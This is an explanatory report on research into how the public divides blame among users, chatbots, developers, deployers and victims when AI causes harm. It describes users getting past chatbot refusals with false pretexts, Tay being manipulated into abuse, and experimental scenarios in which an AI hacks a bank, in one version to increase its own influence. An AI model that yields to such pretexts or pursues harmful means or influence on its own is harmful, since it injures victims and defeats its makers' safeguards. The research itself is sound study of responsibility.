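# How the public assigns blame when an AI system misbehaves under user manipulation

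## Blame, liability and the ways a user can manipulate an AI system

Companies limit what their chatbots and other AI systems will do by training them to decline certain requests, filtering their output and monitoring for abuse. Users sometimes get past these safeguards simply by talking to the system. They lie about why they are asking, or keep pressing after a refusal until the system complies. If someone then suffers harm, several parties could be blamed, and people disagree about how much blame each deserves. Psychologists study how ordinary people divide that blame. Courts and legislatures have to decide the related question of who pays for the harm.

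### One case and five parties

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to get into his former partner's email account. The chatbot declines. He starts again, this time saying that the account belonged to his late mother and that he needs it to settle her affairs. The chatbot explains how to get in. He uses the answer to copy his former partner's private emails and posts them online.

The man is the user, the person who gives the AI system its instructions. The developer, or maker, is the company that built and trained the system. The deployer is the company that offers it to users, perhaps a phone company that has put the chatbot in its app. One firm often fills both roles, but not always. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on a model from OpenAI. The former partner is the victim, who might be blamed if she had ignored a warning to change her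 password. The chatbot itself is the fifth candidate for blame.

### Cause, blame, punishment and liability

A causal judgment is a rating of how far someone's conduct caused the harm. Blame is a moral judgment that someone is at fault for it. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) distinguishes blame from anger and from the judgment that an act was wrong. People can be angry about the weather, but blame is directed at a person, and whoever blames is obliged to give a reason. Judging an act wrong leaves open whether to hold it against the person who did it. Punishment is a penalty for fault, and liability is a legal duty to pay for a harm.

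A party can score high on one of these and low on another. A driver whose wheel comes off causes the crash, but Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, treat her as blameless if she had the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. Liability can also exist without blame. Alicke (2000), in *Culpable Control and the Psychology of Blame*, describes a food plant manager who is legally responsible for tainted meat even though he followed every safety precaution. American criminal law punishes sincere attempts at a crime even when they fail and cause no harm.

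The AI's scores are especially uneven. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) had people read about an AI system that hacked bank accounts because its user openly told it to. On scales from 0 to 100, the AI averaged 62 for cause but only 47 for blame, while the user averaged 82 for cause and 87 for blame. The philosopher Robert Sparrow has argued that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Nguyen and colleagues explain that an AI system has no liability under American tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, because it is not a legal person and so cannot be a defendant or pay anyone. The victim in the email case may blame the chatbot, but she will have to seek compensation from a person or a company.

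### From open instructions to bad teaching

An open instruction is a request for a harmful act made without trickery. The man's first message was one, so if the chatbot had complied, nobody could have said that he deceived it. His intent is clear, and the developer can hardly claim to be surprised, since safeguards exist to stop requests of this sort.

Manipulation is user conduct meant to make an AI system do what its maker tried to prevent. The man's second message disguised his request by giving it a false context. The lie is good evidence of intent, because a person who makes up a story about a dead mother usually knows that the honest request will fail, though people also invent pretexts out of curiosity or to test a system. Whether the maker could have foreseen the manipulation is harder to settle, because developers know that users lie but could not have predicted this particular story.

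Carro and Lagnado encounter the same problem with open instructions. In one of their stories, the developer had learned in testing that its system could attack banks and released it anyway. Participants rated the developer above the user on foreseeability, meaning how far a party could have expected the harm, but blamed the user more. The researchers suggest that the developer may have foreseen harm in general but not this hack by this user. Much of the argument over disguise is about how much general foresight should count.

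A user can also apply repeated pressure, asking again over many messages after the system refuses. Some who do this are stubborn wrongdoers. Others are in distress and have no plan to defeat the system, so they are not manipulating it in the sense above, whatever effect their persistence has. This makes intent less certain than with a lie. But the maker has more evidence, because each refusal leaves a record that the user wants something the system should not give, and monitoring could detect that.

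Users can also teach a system bad behaviour if it keeps learning from the people who talk to it. The harm then falls on strangers, later. It may come from many users who each contributed a little, with different intentions, so it is hard to attribute intent to any one of them. The developer could not have known what the system would pick up, but chose to let it learn from the public.

Fault therefore does not shift steadily from the maker to the user as the user's efforts become more elaborate. Experiments on AI and blame have mostly used undisguised instructions or honest users, so any claim about users who lie has to rely on a theory of how people assign blame, and two such theories are prominent.

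### The Path Model

Malle and colleagues argue that people assign blame by answering a few questions in a standard order. People first notice an event that breaks a norm, such as private letters appearing online. They then look for an agent who caused it. If there is none, they may feel angry or sad but have nobody to blame. If there is one, they judge whether the agent acted intentionally.

If the act was intentional, people consider the agent's reasons for it. Self-defence reduces blame to very little, while a selfish or vengeful motive increases it. If the act was unintentional, people consider whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, meaning that it could both foresee the event and stop it. People assign no blame for an unintentional act unless the agent had both the obligation and the capacity.

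The group's own experiments support the order. People who read about a bad event and could ask anything asked mainly about its cause. When told that an agent had caused it, they asked about intent, and when told that it was intentional, they asked about reasons. They were also slower to revise their blame when new information moved them from one branch of the fork to the other.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the model on four stories of harm involving generative AI, which they classed as unintentional wrongs. They ranked the victim, user and deployer by each participant's answers about cause, intent, obligation and capacity, and compared the ranks with the fault that the participant assigned. The model predicted fairly well which party would receive more fault. Among parties who had caused the harm without meaning to, the higher-ranked one received at least as much fault in 84% of 381 pairs,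 against about 58% when the researchers shuffled the shares at random. The model predicted the amount of fault poorly, as parties with identical answers received shares within ten percentage points of each other in only 37% of pairs.

In the email case, the user caused the harm intentionally, out of spite. The chatbot's blame is harder to assess. Malle and colleagues require that an agent be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour to them, so people who think a chatbot cannot do this will not blame it. Anyone who still considers it a candidate for blame will probably put it on the unintentional branch, because it gave the answer without aiming to help with a break-in. The user's lie therefore reduces the chatbot's blame by removing intent, but people can still ask whether the chatbot should have, and could have, recognised the lie.

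People don't automatically excuse a human who was deceived. Malle and colleagues cite experiments by Young, Nichols and Saxe in which participants judged agents with false beliefs to be less justified in their assumptions than agents with true beliefs, and blamed them more even when no harm resulted. People apparently consider whether the mistaken person should have known better.

The companies also fall on the unintentional branch. Their role obliges them to prevent harm, so blame depends on their capacity to do so. A developer that knew this sort of pretext worked and did nothing about it had plenty of capacity, while one that had searched hard for such pretexts and blocked those it found had less. The deployer may be unable to retrain the model but can still add filters or monitoring. The victim's ignored warning matters in the same way. Malle and colleagues report research on rape in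 which people who dwelt on what the victim could have done differently judged the assault more preventable and, in turn, blamed her more.

### Culpable control

Alicke starts from personal control, which depends on whether the person acted freely and knowingly, how much the act contributed to the outcome, and whether the person wanted and foresaw that outcome. All three come in degrees, and threats, incapacities or other people's interventions can weaken them. Alicke adds "process control", the idea that people will blame someone for letting a constraint arise, as when a man locks himself out of his house with an appliance running and so causes a fire.

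So far, Alicke's account overlaps heavily with the Path Model. But he also holds that observers immediately feel dislike or sympathy in response to the harm and the people involved, and that these reactions bias how they interpret the evidence. In what he calls "blame validation", observers exaggerate the control of whoever provokes the most negative feeling, demand less proof, or look for facts that support the blame. In an experiment in *Culpable Causation* (Alicke, 1992), participants more often named a speeding driver as the main cause of an accident when he was rushing home to hide cocaine than when he was rushing to hide an anniversary gift for his parents.

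In the email case, the user has strong control in every respect. The lie reduces what the chatbot could foresee, and the man's later acts reduce the causal contribution of everyone who acted before him. The developer is open to blame mainly through process control, because it released a system that users could manipulate with a made-up story.

The theories make different predictions when people's feelings about the parties change but the facts do not. Alicke would expect people to find a company more negligent on the same evidence if they already dislike it. He would also expect them to put most of the blame on the liar, and little on the companies, if they find the liar repulsive enough.

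Malle and colleagues doubt that this is bias. A man with cocaine to hide may well drive faster and pay less attention, so participants could have been making a sensible inference, but the study did not measure what they inferred. Malle and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis in which outcome severity had an average correlation of only .17 with blame. In their own experiments, people lowered blame after hearing mitigating facts about as readily as they raised it after hearing aggravating ones. Alicke has kept his view, and *What Is Blame and Why Do We Love It?* (Alicke, Rogers and Taylor, 2018) describes blame as a judgment in which people change their standards of evidence to support an initial hypothesis.

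Some of the disagreement may depend on the setting. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the Path Model, emphasizes that communities expect people to justify their blame with evidence. Jurors feel that demand when they deliberate, but people answering anonymous online surveys mostly don't. Alicke's effects may therefore be stronger in these surveys, which supply much of the evidence about AI, than in a courtroom.

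### Separate ratings and shares of 100

Researchers measure blame in two ways, and the results are not interchangeable. They can ask people either to rate each party separately, say from 0 to 100, or to divide 100 points of fault among the parties, so that each gets a fault share.

If a respondent rates the user's blame at 90 and the chatbot's and developer's at 45 each, their proportional shares are 50, 25 and 25 percent. If the deployer is added, also at 45, the shares become 40, 20, 20 and 20 percent. The user's share falls by ten percentage points even though the respondent's rating of the user hasn't changed.

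The trade-off follows from requiring the shares of blame to total 100. Under that rule, the covariances between one party's share and each of the other shares add up to minus the variance of that party's share. Some shares must therefore be negatively correlated if respondents' answers differ at all, whatever respondents believe.

In the first study of *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024), 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility for moral violations by AI systems, such as photo software that labelled African Americans as gorillas. None of the cases involved user manipulation, and participants could not assign a share to the user. On average, the programmer received 40.5%, the company 34.8%, the government 16.9% and the AI 7.8%. Every pair of shares was negatively correlated. Joo dropped the 100% limit in the next study to avoid the response biases of a forced choice.

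When people rate each party's blame separately instead of dividing it into shares, blame for an AI and blame for its developers can rise together. In *Moral Reasoning in a Digital Age* (2024), Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues asked 501 people to imagine that an app had misidentified a mushroom and that a friend had been poisoned as a result. In this scenario, the app misled an honest user. People who blamed the AI more also tended to blame its developers more, with a correlation of .63. Respondents who see the product and its maker as one thing can raise both ratings, whereas with shares they would have to take the points from someone else.

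Rating each party separately does not entirely remove the trade-off. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer to their stories, ratings of the user fell, even though the ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. Asking participants to divide blame into shares also makes sense, because many juries must divide fault in percentages. But an AI cannot pay, so any share it receives must be reassigned. Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when that share moves to the user or the victim instead of the deployer.

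### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

When a learning system does harm, it may be that nobody deserves the blame, an idea Kneer and Christen trace to the philosopher Andreas Matthias. On this view, there is a responsibility gap when the system's users and makers had too little control over it to be at fault and blaming the machine makes no sense. Several philosophers deny that such gaps exist, and others argue that a human supervisor can usually take the responsibility. A gap is less likely when a user lies to the system than when a crowd teaches it badly, because the liar, at least, acted with intent.

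Ordinary people do not seem to share the philosophers' reluctance to hold machines morally responsible. Kneer and Christen told participants in the United States, Japan and Germany about an aircraft, flown by either a human or an AI, that bombed surrendering soldiers. The commander had ordered an attack on a factory, so the pilot had disobeyed orders and had not been manipulated. On average, participants rated the AI pilot's moral responsibility above the midpoint of the scale, but below the human pilot's.

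The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe excessive responsibility placed on the nearest human operator. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it at a person's expense. A distressed user who kept asking until the safeguards failed, and whom everyone then described as having manipulated the machine, would be a better example than the man who lied to get into the email account, because he earned his blame.

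## Microsoft's Tay and experiments on blaming the machine

On March 23, 2016, Microsoft released a chatbot called Tay on Twitter, and within a day users had led it to post racist and sexist abuse. Microsoft, which both developed and deployed Tay, gave it the persona of an American woman aged 18 to 24 and, as TechRadar reported in *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*, advertised that it would get smarter the more people chatted with it. The episode started an early public argument about whether to blame a misbehaving AI system, its maker or its users, and psychologists later based experiments on such incidents.

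### Sixteen hours on Twitter

*Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how users steered their conversations with Tay towards race and politics. Tay then posted messages praising Hitler and insulting Zoe Quinn, a game designer who was already a target of online harassment. Microsoft took the account offline after sixteen hours, reactivated it a week later, and soon withdrew it again.

Tay had a "repeat after me" function, so some users openly told it what to post, and nothing in Tay stopped them. Others baited it into making offensive posts. In an example from Ethics Unwrapped, an ethics teaching site at the University of Texas, a user suggested to Tay that Jews were probably behind the September 11 attacks, and Tay soon posted the claim as fact. This is closer to teaching Tay something false than to giving it an instruction. Neff and Nagy also cite a report that people on the message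 boards 4chan and 8chan showed one another how to get racist statements out of Tay. Those users were manipulating it on purpose, though others may only have been curious.

The right division of blame could therefore vary by post, with the user deserving more for dictating a slogan and Microsoft deserving more when Tay composed an insult that perhaps nobody had asked for.

### Microsoft's explanations

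Microsoft's account of the episode changed over two days. In its earliest statement, which Ingram (2016) quoted in *Microsoft's Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*, the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns", but blamed nobody. In another statement the same day, March 24, reported in eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a spokesperson blamed Tay's behaviour on "a coordinated effort by some users" to abuse its commenting skills.

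The next day Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised. *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) treated the apology as an admission of fault, but Lee still gave the earlier explanation of a coordinated attack by "a subset of people". He added that Microsoft had prepared for many types of abuse but "had made a critical oversight for this specific attack", as quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft apologizes for 'critical oversight' following Tay's meltdown*.

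In the Path Model's terms, Lee treated the users' actions as intentional and Microsoft's failure as unintentional. He accepted that Microsoft had an obligation to prevent the abuse. He was more guarded about its capacity to do so, and the word "specific" limits the failure to one method that Microsoft had not foreseen.

Critics replied that Microsoft only needed to foresee abuse in general. Quinn wrote that designers who do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people have failed. Sinders, another critic whom Neff and Nagy quote, said it was a design flaw that people could teach a bot to be racist, and a large oversight to release such a bot on a platform with a long history of harassment. In Microsoft's favour, Tay used the technology of XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot with 20 million registered users, mostly on Chinese social media, where by all accounts it behaved well. That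 suggests that Twitter's users made the difference, although Microsoft had chosen to release Tay there. The AI company xAI has since offered explanations similar to Microsoft's for the behaviour of its chatbot Grok.

### Reactions on Twitter and in the press

Neff and Nagy collected 1,000 tweets about Tay's actions and personality, each from a different user, posted between March 23 and April 6, 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, sorted them by wording and tone, then compared their interpretations. They gave no counts, so their study shows which views people expressed but not how common each was.

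One group of tweets presented Tay as a victim. Their writers described it as naive and vulnerable, or as a mirror of the people who had talked to it, and blamed Twitter, millennials or humanity in general. One writer asked why Microsoft should apologise, since Tay had only reflected what people find funny. The other group presented Tay as a threat. Their writers compared it to the machines in the *Terminator* films and worried that nobody could control such technology.

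Both themes largely leave out Microsoft's negligence. In the first, bad users corrupted a neutral tool, and in the second, technology escaped human control altogether. This may be partly because Neff and Nagy looked for comments on Tay itself, and people angry only at Microsoft may have had little to say about Tay's personality. Still, the victim theme is an early sign that some people can excuse an AI because users manipulated it, and can excuse its maker for the same reason.

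News coverage also blamed Twitter users more often than Microsoft. In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) analysed 56 stories about Tay from thirteen Spanish- and English-language news sites. Three coders recorded whom each story held responsible, what it gave as the cause and whom it presented as harmed. Their agreement was 0.91 on a scale where 1 is perfect. 40% of the stories held Twitter users responsible, and 17% held Microsoft responsible.

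A third of the stories attributed Tay's behavior to an orchestrated attack, 18% to the interaction between people and the software, and 14% to a failure of the machine-learning code. More surprisingly, a third presented Tay itself as the victim, while only 12% mentioned the women and the ethnic and religious groups that its posts had insulted.

Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that the press adopted Microsoft's version of events. They point out that the explanation of an orchestrated attack came from Lee himself, and that 21% of the stories repeated remarks that the company's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made at a Microsoft conference that month. They argue that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for what it did, but that only the people who designed and released it are accountable.

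The figures fit that reading, but they cannot show that Microsoft persuaded anyone. Reporters who had never seen Lee's statement might also have blamed the trolls because the trolls had behaved badly. A story can name users as the cause and still fault the company. In the sample of headlines in the Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016), most stories stated or implied that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse, though a surprising number gave the impression that Twitter had ruined an innocent chatbot.

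### Experiments built on real incidents

People who reacted to Tay in 2016 were all responding to one event, and many had already heard Microsoft's explanation. Experimenters can instead give people the same story with one detail changed. In *Attributions of Morality and Mind to Artificial Intelligence after Real-World Moral Violations*, Shank and DeSanti (2018) used seven events from the news, including a beauty contest in which an AI judge picked mostly light-skinned winners. They varied whether the story ended in a moral violation and whether it included information about the algorithm.

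Tay was probably one of the seven. *Perceptions of Violations by Artificial and Human Actors across Moral Foundations* (Maninger and Shank, 2022) mentions Twitter bots that used racist slurs, and cites both Neff and Nagy's article and the 2018 experiment as sources.

When the story ended in a violation, participants attributed more wrongness to the AI, but not to the organisation, the programmers or the users. This does not show that people blamed the AI most, because the comparison is between two endings of the same story, and the organisation could have received a high rating under both. Even when the story contained a violation, only 43.5% of participants were certain that anything immoral had happened.

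The result for users reveals little about manipulation, because in cases like the beauty contest nobody tricked the system. It also does not explain why the AI's rating moved when the others did not. People may judge whoever the story shows acting. Joo raises this problem with the first two studies in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, where the AI was the only party the stories explicitly presented as an agent. Or people may blame an AI when they think it has a mind. Shank and DeSanti found some support for this explanation, as participants who perceived more mind in the AI also attributed more intention and wrongness to it.

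### Mind perception as a cause of blame

Psychologists usually divide mind perception into agency, the capacity to plan and act, and experience, the capacity to feel. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) cites earlier research finding that people see moderate agency but little experience in AI systems. Both could matter for blame, because an agent that cannot plan cannot intend harm, and Joo argues that an agent that cannot feel cannot fully grasp how its conduct affects others.

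Joo's participants read about AI systems that did harm without any manipulation by a user, and they saw little mind in them. In the first study, they rated the AI on average 2.5 out of 7 for agency and 1.6 for experience. But participants who saw more mind in the AI gave it more of the responsibility. With each extra point of mind perception, the AI's share was 3.8 percentage points higher and the company's was about three points lower. When Joo entered agency and experience together, experience was the stronger predictor. Each extra point of experience went with about four percentage points more responsibility for the AI, compared with one for agency.

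These are correlations, and blaming an AI may lead people to see a mind in it. Joo therefore varied how human the AI seemed. In the second study, 163 people read about an AI that had put high-status people first in the queue for vaccines or had censored important news. For some participants, the AI had a name, an age, a height and hobbies. In the vaccine story, Joo described it as a tall 30-year-old man named Tay who liked hiking and had a dog. The other participants read about an ordinary AI program.

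The personal details raised the AI's average fault rating from 2.36 to 3.03 on a scale from 1 to 7. They did not change how much people liked, trusted or feared the AI, so dislike probably doesn't explain the increase.

The third study, with 101 people, was about an AI that showed violent videos to a small child. This time Joo also described what the programmer, the company and the team managing the AI had each done, so the AI was no longer the only actor. Participants again divided 100% of the responsibility. A human-like AI called Tony received 10.2% on average, compared with 5.8% for an AI without a persona. The company's share was 23.2% when the AI was Tony, down from 29.5% when it had no persona.

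The evidence that perceived mind causes blame is real but modest. The description of Tony said that he could make intentional decisions, which gives readers a reason to blame him regardless of what they infer from his love of the guitar. Joo also used one-tailed tests in the third study, which count a difference only in the predicted direction. The p-values for the AI and the company were .04 and .045, below the usual .05 threshold, but two-tailed tests would have roughly doubled both and put them above it. Nguyen and colleagues found only a weak link between mind perception and fault among mock jurors.

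### Why Joo's two measures disagree

Joo had also predicted that a more human-like AI would draw blame away from people. In the two studies that used shares of 100, the company's share fell. In the second study, where participants rated each party separately, ratings for the company, the programmers and the government rose slightly, but none of these increases was statistically significant.

Joo suggests that people think harder about each party's role when they have a fixed total to divide, and that free ratings let them blame everyone in a more general way. But arithmetic alone could produce much of the disagreement. The table converts the average ratings from the second study into shares of 100, counting the bottom of the scale as zero fault.

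| Party | Rating, plain AI | Rating, human-like AI | Implied share, plain AI | Implied share, human-like AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.36 | 3.03 | 9.2% | 12.4% |
| Programmers | 5.78 | 6.13 | 32.3% | 31.2% |
| Company | 5.63 | 6.04 | 31.3% | 30.7% |
| Government | 5.02 | 5.23 | 27.2% | 25.7% |

Every party's blame rating rose, but each human party's share of the total fell because the AI's rating started low and grew fastest. Participants faulted the company at least as much as before, so its smaller share does not mean that the persona reduced the blame they gave it.

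Arithmetic does not explain why the company's share of the blame, in particular, should fall. In the third study it fell by more than six points, while the AI's share rose by just over four and the programmer's also rose. Joo suggests that people find it easier to excuse a company, whose structure is opaque, than a programmer who clearly built the system. That may be right, but Joo did not predict in advance which party would be blamed less, and the only experimental evidence that it is the company is the borderline result in the third study.

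### People who refuse to blame machines

People disagree over whether blaming a machine makes sense, which averages like these don't show. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) ran three studies with a total of 1,153 people. Participants read about an AI that rejected a job applicant or gave an emergency patient low priority. Nobody manipulated the AI in these scenarios. They call the employer or hospital that ran the system the "user", while this report calls it the deployer.

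Participants rated how much blame the AI, its developer and its deployer deserved, and explained their ratings of the AI in their own words. Of the 993 explanations the researchers could classify, 174 rejected the idea of blaming a machine, 417 pointed to the AI's own part in the decision or said outright that it was to blame, and 443 mentioned its programming or its programmers; some explanations fell into more than one category. Participants who rejected the idea of blaming a machine gave the AI almost no blame, while those who accepted it blamed the AI about as much as the companies.

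These attitudes predicted blame for the AI far better than the facts of the case did. The statistical model accounted for about 44% of the variation in blame for the AI when it included participants' explanations, and about 3% when it didn't. Part of that gap is nearly circular, since someone who has just given the AI a zero will naturally explain that machines cannot deserve blame. The facts did affect how participants judged the companies. When the AI justified its decision by the victim's sex or race, participants blamed the developer and the deployer more, but their blame for the AI hardly increased.

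Lima and colleagues told some participants that the AI had learned whom to prioritise without explicit rules from its developer, but this had no clear effect on blame. If the result carries over to cases like Tay's, a maker gains little by explaining that its system learned the bad behaviour by itself. Participants in Wilson, Stefanik and Shank's *How Do People Judge the Immorality of Artificial Intelligence Versus Humans* (2022) similarly often said, in their own words, that an AI had no agency and was programmed, and so did not intend the harm.

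### Does the machine become a scapegoat?

Several of these researchers worry that companies could escape blame by letting the public blame the machine. If that happens, people who blame the AI more should blame its maker less. But Lima and colleagues found that participants who accepted that machines could be at fault blamed developers slightly more than other participants did. Some may have held the developer responsible for the AI much as an employer is responsible for a subordinate.

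Evidence is mixed on whether AI attracts more blame when things go badly, as a good scapegoat should. In *Guilty Artificial Minds*, Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people blamed artificial agents less for bad outcomes than for neutral ones. Lima and colleagues found that people blamed the AI more when the patient died, but in their second study the death increased blame for the hospital by considerably more.

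Other evidence partly supports the worry. Shank, DeSanti and Maninger (2019), in *When Are Artificial Intelligence vs. Human Agents Faulted for Wrongdoing*, found that people faulted humans who monitored an AI less than humans who decided alone. The reduction was associated with the AI's involvement rather than with any human-like quality. Maninger and Shank found that people generally blame an artificial agent less than a human for the same act, so some of the blame that the human escapes may disappear rather than pass to the machine.

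On balance, the machine does not work well as a scapegoat when people can blame each party as much as they like. The risk is greater when they must divide a fixed total, as many juries do, but even then people assigned Joo's human-like AI only about a tenth of the responsibility. In the coverage of Tay, the users came much closer to being scapegoats, and many stories treated the machine as their victim.

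### From Tay to current chatbots

Tay kept learning from the public while it was running. Developers train most current chatbots before release, and conversations do not change the underlying model, although companies may use them to train later versions. A user who manipulates such a chatbot usually affects only what it does for that user. This makes harm easier to trace to one person than it was when thousands of people were talking to Tay.

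Current chatbots also refuse many requests that Tay would have carried out, so users often have to work harder to make them produce abusive output. But since Tay, developers have had reason to expect that some users will try to make a public chatbot abusive, so a company's defense that it did not foresee a specific attack is less persuasive now than it was in 2016.

The experiments are also dated. Joo collected the data in January and February 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the participants saw little mind in the AI systems they read about. People who now talk to fluent chatbots every day may see more, and Joo's findings suggest they would then blame the AI more. Carro and Lagnado's 2026 experiments are closer to current systems, but they vary what the user and the AI each contribute to a harm rather than repeating Joo's or Shank and DeSanti's designs.

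## The bank-hacking experiments comparing user, AI and developer

In all five of Carro and Lagnado's studies, a powerful AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, costing the bank and its customers millions of dollars. In most versions, a man named Henry Brown was using the system just before the hack. The researchers varied what Henry asked for, who carried out the hack and which other parties appeared in the story.

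Depending on the version, Henry openly orders the hack, asks for something harmless or just talks about his plans. He never tricks the system, so the studies don't directly test manipulation. They are evidence about open instructions and about AI systems that choose to do harm without being told to.

### How the studies worked

Carro and Lagnado recruited native English speakers in the United Kingdom and the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant read one version of the story and rated each party separately, from 0 to 100, on how far it caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, how far it could have foreseen the outcome, and how likely the hack would have been without it. Participants also explained their ratings in their own words.

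The experiments covered only two countries, but that may not matter much. Kneer and Christen found that people in the United States, Japan and Germany made very similar judgments about whether humans are responsible for harm done by AI systems they supervise.

Carro and Lagnado mainly varied AI agency, meaning how much the AI decides for itself. At low agency, the user sets both the goal and the means, and the AI carries out the plan. At medium agency, the user sets the goal and the AI chooses the means. At high agency, the AI chooses both. The table gives the average blame ratings.

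| Study and version | Participants | Human | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 50 | 45.0 | 78.4 | not in story |
| 2: User orders the hack (low agency) | 54 | 86.7 | 47.4 | not in story |
| 2: User asks for money (medium agency) | 56 | 49.7 | 73.7 | not in story |
| 2: User only mentions his plans (high agency) | 52 | 49.4 | 73.2 | not in story |
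| 3: AI orders the hack, human carries it out | 78 | 87.1 | 57.3 | not in story |
| 3: AI asks for money, human chooses to hack | 82 | 93.9 | 25.9 | not in story |
| 4: User orders the hack, developer ignored its tests | 81 | 87.5 | 49.2 | 77.8 |
| 4: User asks for money, developer skipped tests | 78 | 36.4 | 68.5 | 82.2 |
| 5: User orders the hack, AI has two parts | 80 | 92.9 | 48.1 and 49.7 | not in story |
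| 5: User asks for money, AI has two parts | 80 | 28.2 | 69.9 and 79.3 | not in story |

The three groups in Study 2 add up to 162 people, although Carro and Lagnado report recruiting 159. The discrepancy is too small to affect the averages much.

### Ordering a crime and asking for money

In Study 1, Henry asks the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI works out by itself that the best way is to hack a bank. Participants blamed the AI far more than they blamed Henry, and also rated it higher for cause and foreseeability.

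Carro and Lagnado considered three possible reasons: the AI was closer to the losses than Henry was, it broke a norm while he made an innocent request, and it intended the hack while he did not. Participants' own explanations fit the last two better. About 26% of the explanations mentioned intent or foreseeability, 20% autonomy and 18% a broken norm.

Study 2 is a better test of whether closeness to the harm matters, because the AI carries out the hack in every version. People still blamed Henry more than the AI when he told it to make money by infiltrating accounts at the bank (86.7 versus 47.4), so they weren't simply blaming whoever was closest to the harm. When he asked only for money, they blamed the AI more (73.7 versus 49.7).

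Carro and Lagnado attribute the reversal to autonomy. If an AI reliably does what it is told, people treat it as a mechanism that connects the user's order to the outcome, and hold the user responsible for both. If the AI has discretion, the request is less closely connected to the outcome, so people blame the AI for its choice. In earlier research where both parties were human, people tended to see the person who carried out an order as a greater cause than the person who gave it.

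The story describes Henry as "a malicious user" when he orders the hack, but simply as "a user" when he asks for money. Some of the 37-point difference in his blame could come from that label. A criminal order would probably raise his blame a lot even without the label, but the study cannot show by how much.

Autonomy is a weaker explanation for the results of the high-agency version. In this version, Henry tells the AI only that he has ideas for political projects and wants to fund a campaign. The AI infers that money would increase its own influence in society, and hacks the bank. It chose the goal as well as the means, yet participants blamed it no more than when Henry had asked for money. They may have cared mainly about who chose the crime, and little about whether the AI also chose the goal.

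Henry's blame rating in this version is also surprising. It averaged 49.4, almost the same as when he asked the AI for money, though here he only talked about his ambitions. Perhaps some participants thought he should have been more careful around such a powerful system. Others may have been reluctant to clear the only human in the story of all blame.

### Why the AI is still blamed when it obeys

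Participants rated each party separately, so the AI's average of 47.4 does not mean that they assigned it nearly half the blame. Henry's share of the combined ratings was about 65%, and the AI's was about 35%. When Henry asked only for money, the AI's share was about 60%.

Participants varied widely in how much they blamed the obedient AI, so the average doesn't mean that most of them thought it was moderately to blame. The standard deviation of its ratings, a measure of how much they varied, was 33 points. Ratings spread evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so many participants must have chosen numbers near 0 or 100. Some may have refused to blame a machine at all while others blamed it heavily, but Carro and Lagnado did not report separate averages for such groups.

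One possible reason some participants blamed the AI is that it did most of the work, even at low agency. Henry named the bank and the crime, but the AI found the security flaws, got past the protections and moved the money. Another is that participants thought the hack would have been about as unlikely without the AI (an average likelihood of 22 out of 100) as without Henry (24 out of 100).

The AI also had all the information it needed to recognise the crime, since Henry disguised nothing. Under the Path Model, people who believe that an AI can understand norms could conclude that it was able to refuse and should have done so. The story mentions no safeguards, but participants who had seen chatbots decline requests may have expected this one to decline too.

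Another possibility is that participants used the AI's scale to blame its developer, which did not appear in Study 2. Study 4 makes this less likely. The developer was in that story and had its own scale, but the obedient AI's rating still averaged 49.2. If participants had been using the AI as a substitute for the developer, the AI's rating should have fallen.

Perceiving a mind in the AI could also increase blame, as Joo found, but Carro and Lagnado did not measure mind perception. Thinking about the humans behind an AI seems to reduce the blame it receives. Lima and colleagues found that participants who mentioned an AI's developer or its user (the hospital or employer that ran it) when explaining their judgment blamed the AI less than those who did not. A story about a malicious user giving orders probably also makes people think about the humans involved.

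### When the AI gives the orders

Study 3 swaps the roles of the human and the AI. In one version, a "rogue" AI tells Henry to make money by infiltrating the bank, and he does. In the other, the AI tells him to make money quickly, and he decides to hack the bank. Carro and Lagnado compared the results with those of Study 2 to see how people judge a human and an AI that do the same thing.

Participants gave Henry an average blame rating of 87.1 for carrying out the AI's order, almost the same as the 86.7 he received for giving the order in Study 2. The AI received 57.3 for giving the order and 47.4 for carrying it out, a difference that was not statistically significant. When both parties knowingly took part in the crime, participants blamed the human more, whether he gave the order or carried it out.

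By contrast, when the request was only for money, whoever chose to hack, human or AI, received more blame than the one who made the request. Henry's blame rating for hacking was 93.9, compared with 73.7 for the AI. An AI that asked for money was rated only 25.9 when a human responded by hacking a bank, about half of Henry's rating for the same request.

Following an order reduced blame much more for the AI than for the human. A human who chose to hack received a blame rating of 93.9, and one who followed an order to hack received 87.1, a difference of about seven points. For the AI, the rating fell by 26 points, from 73.7 to 47.4. Participants apparently thought that Henry could have refused, but that the AI was less free to do so.

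If that is why obedience reduces the blame on the AI, the excuse could weaken as people get used to systems that refuse harmful requests, because an AI that normally refuses looks less like a tool that must do as it is told. Manipulation could make the AI's ability to refuse more obvious, since the user has to get past its refusals before it will help.

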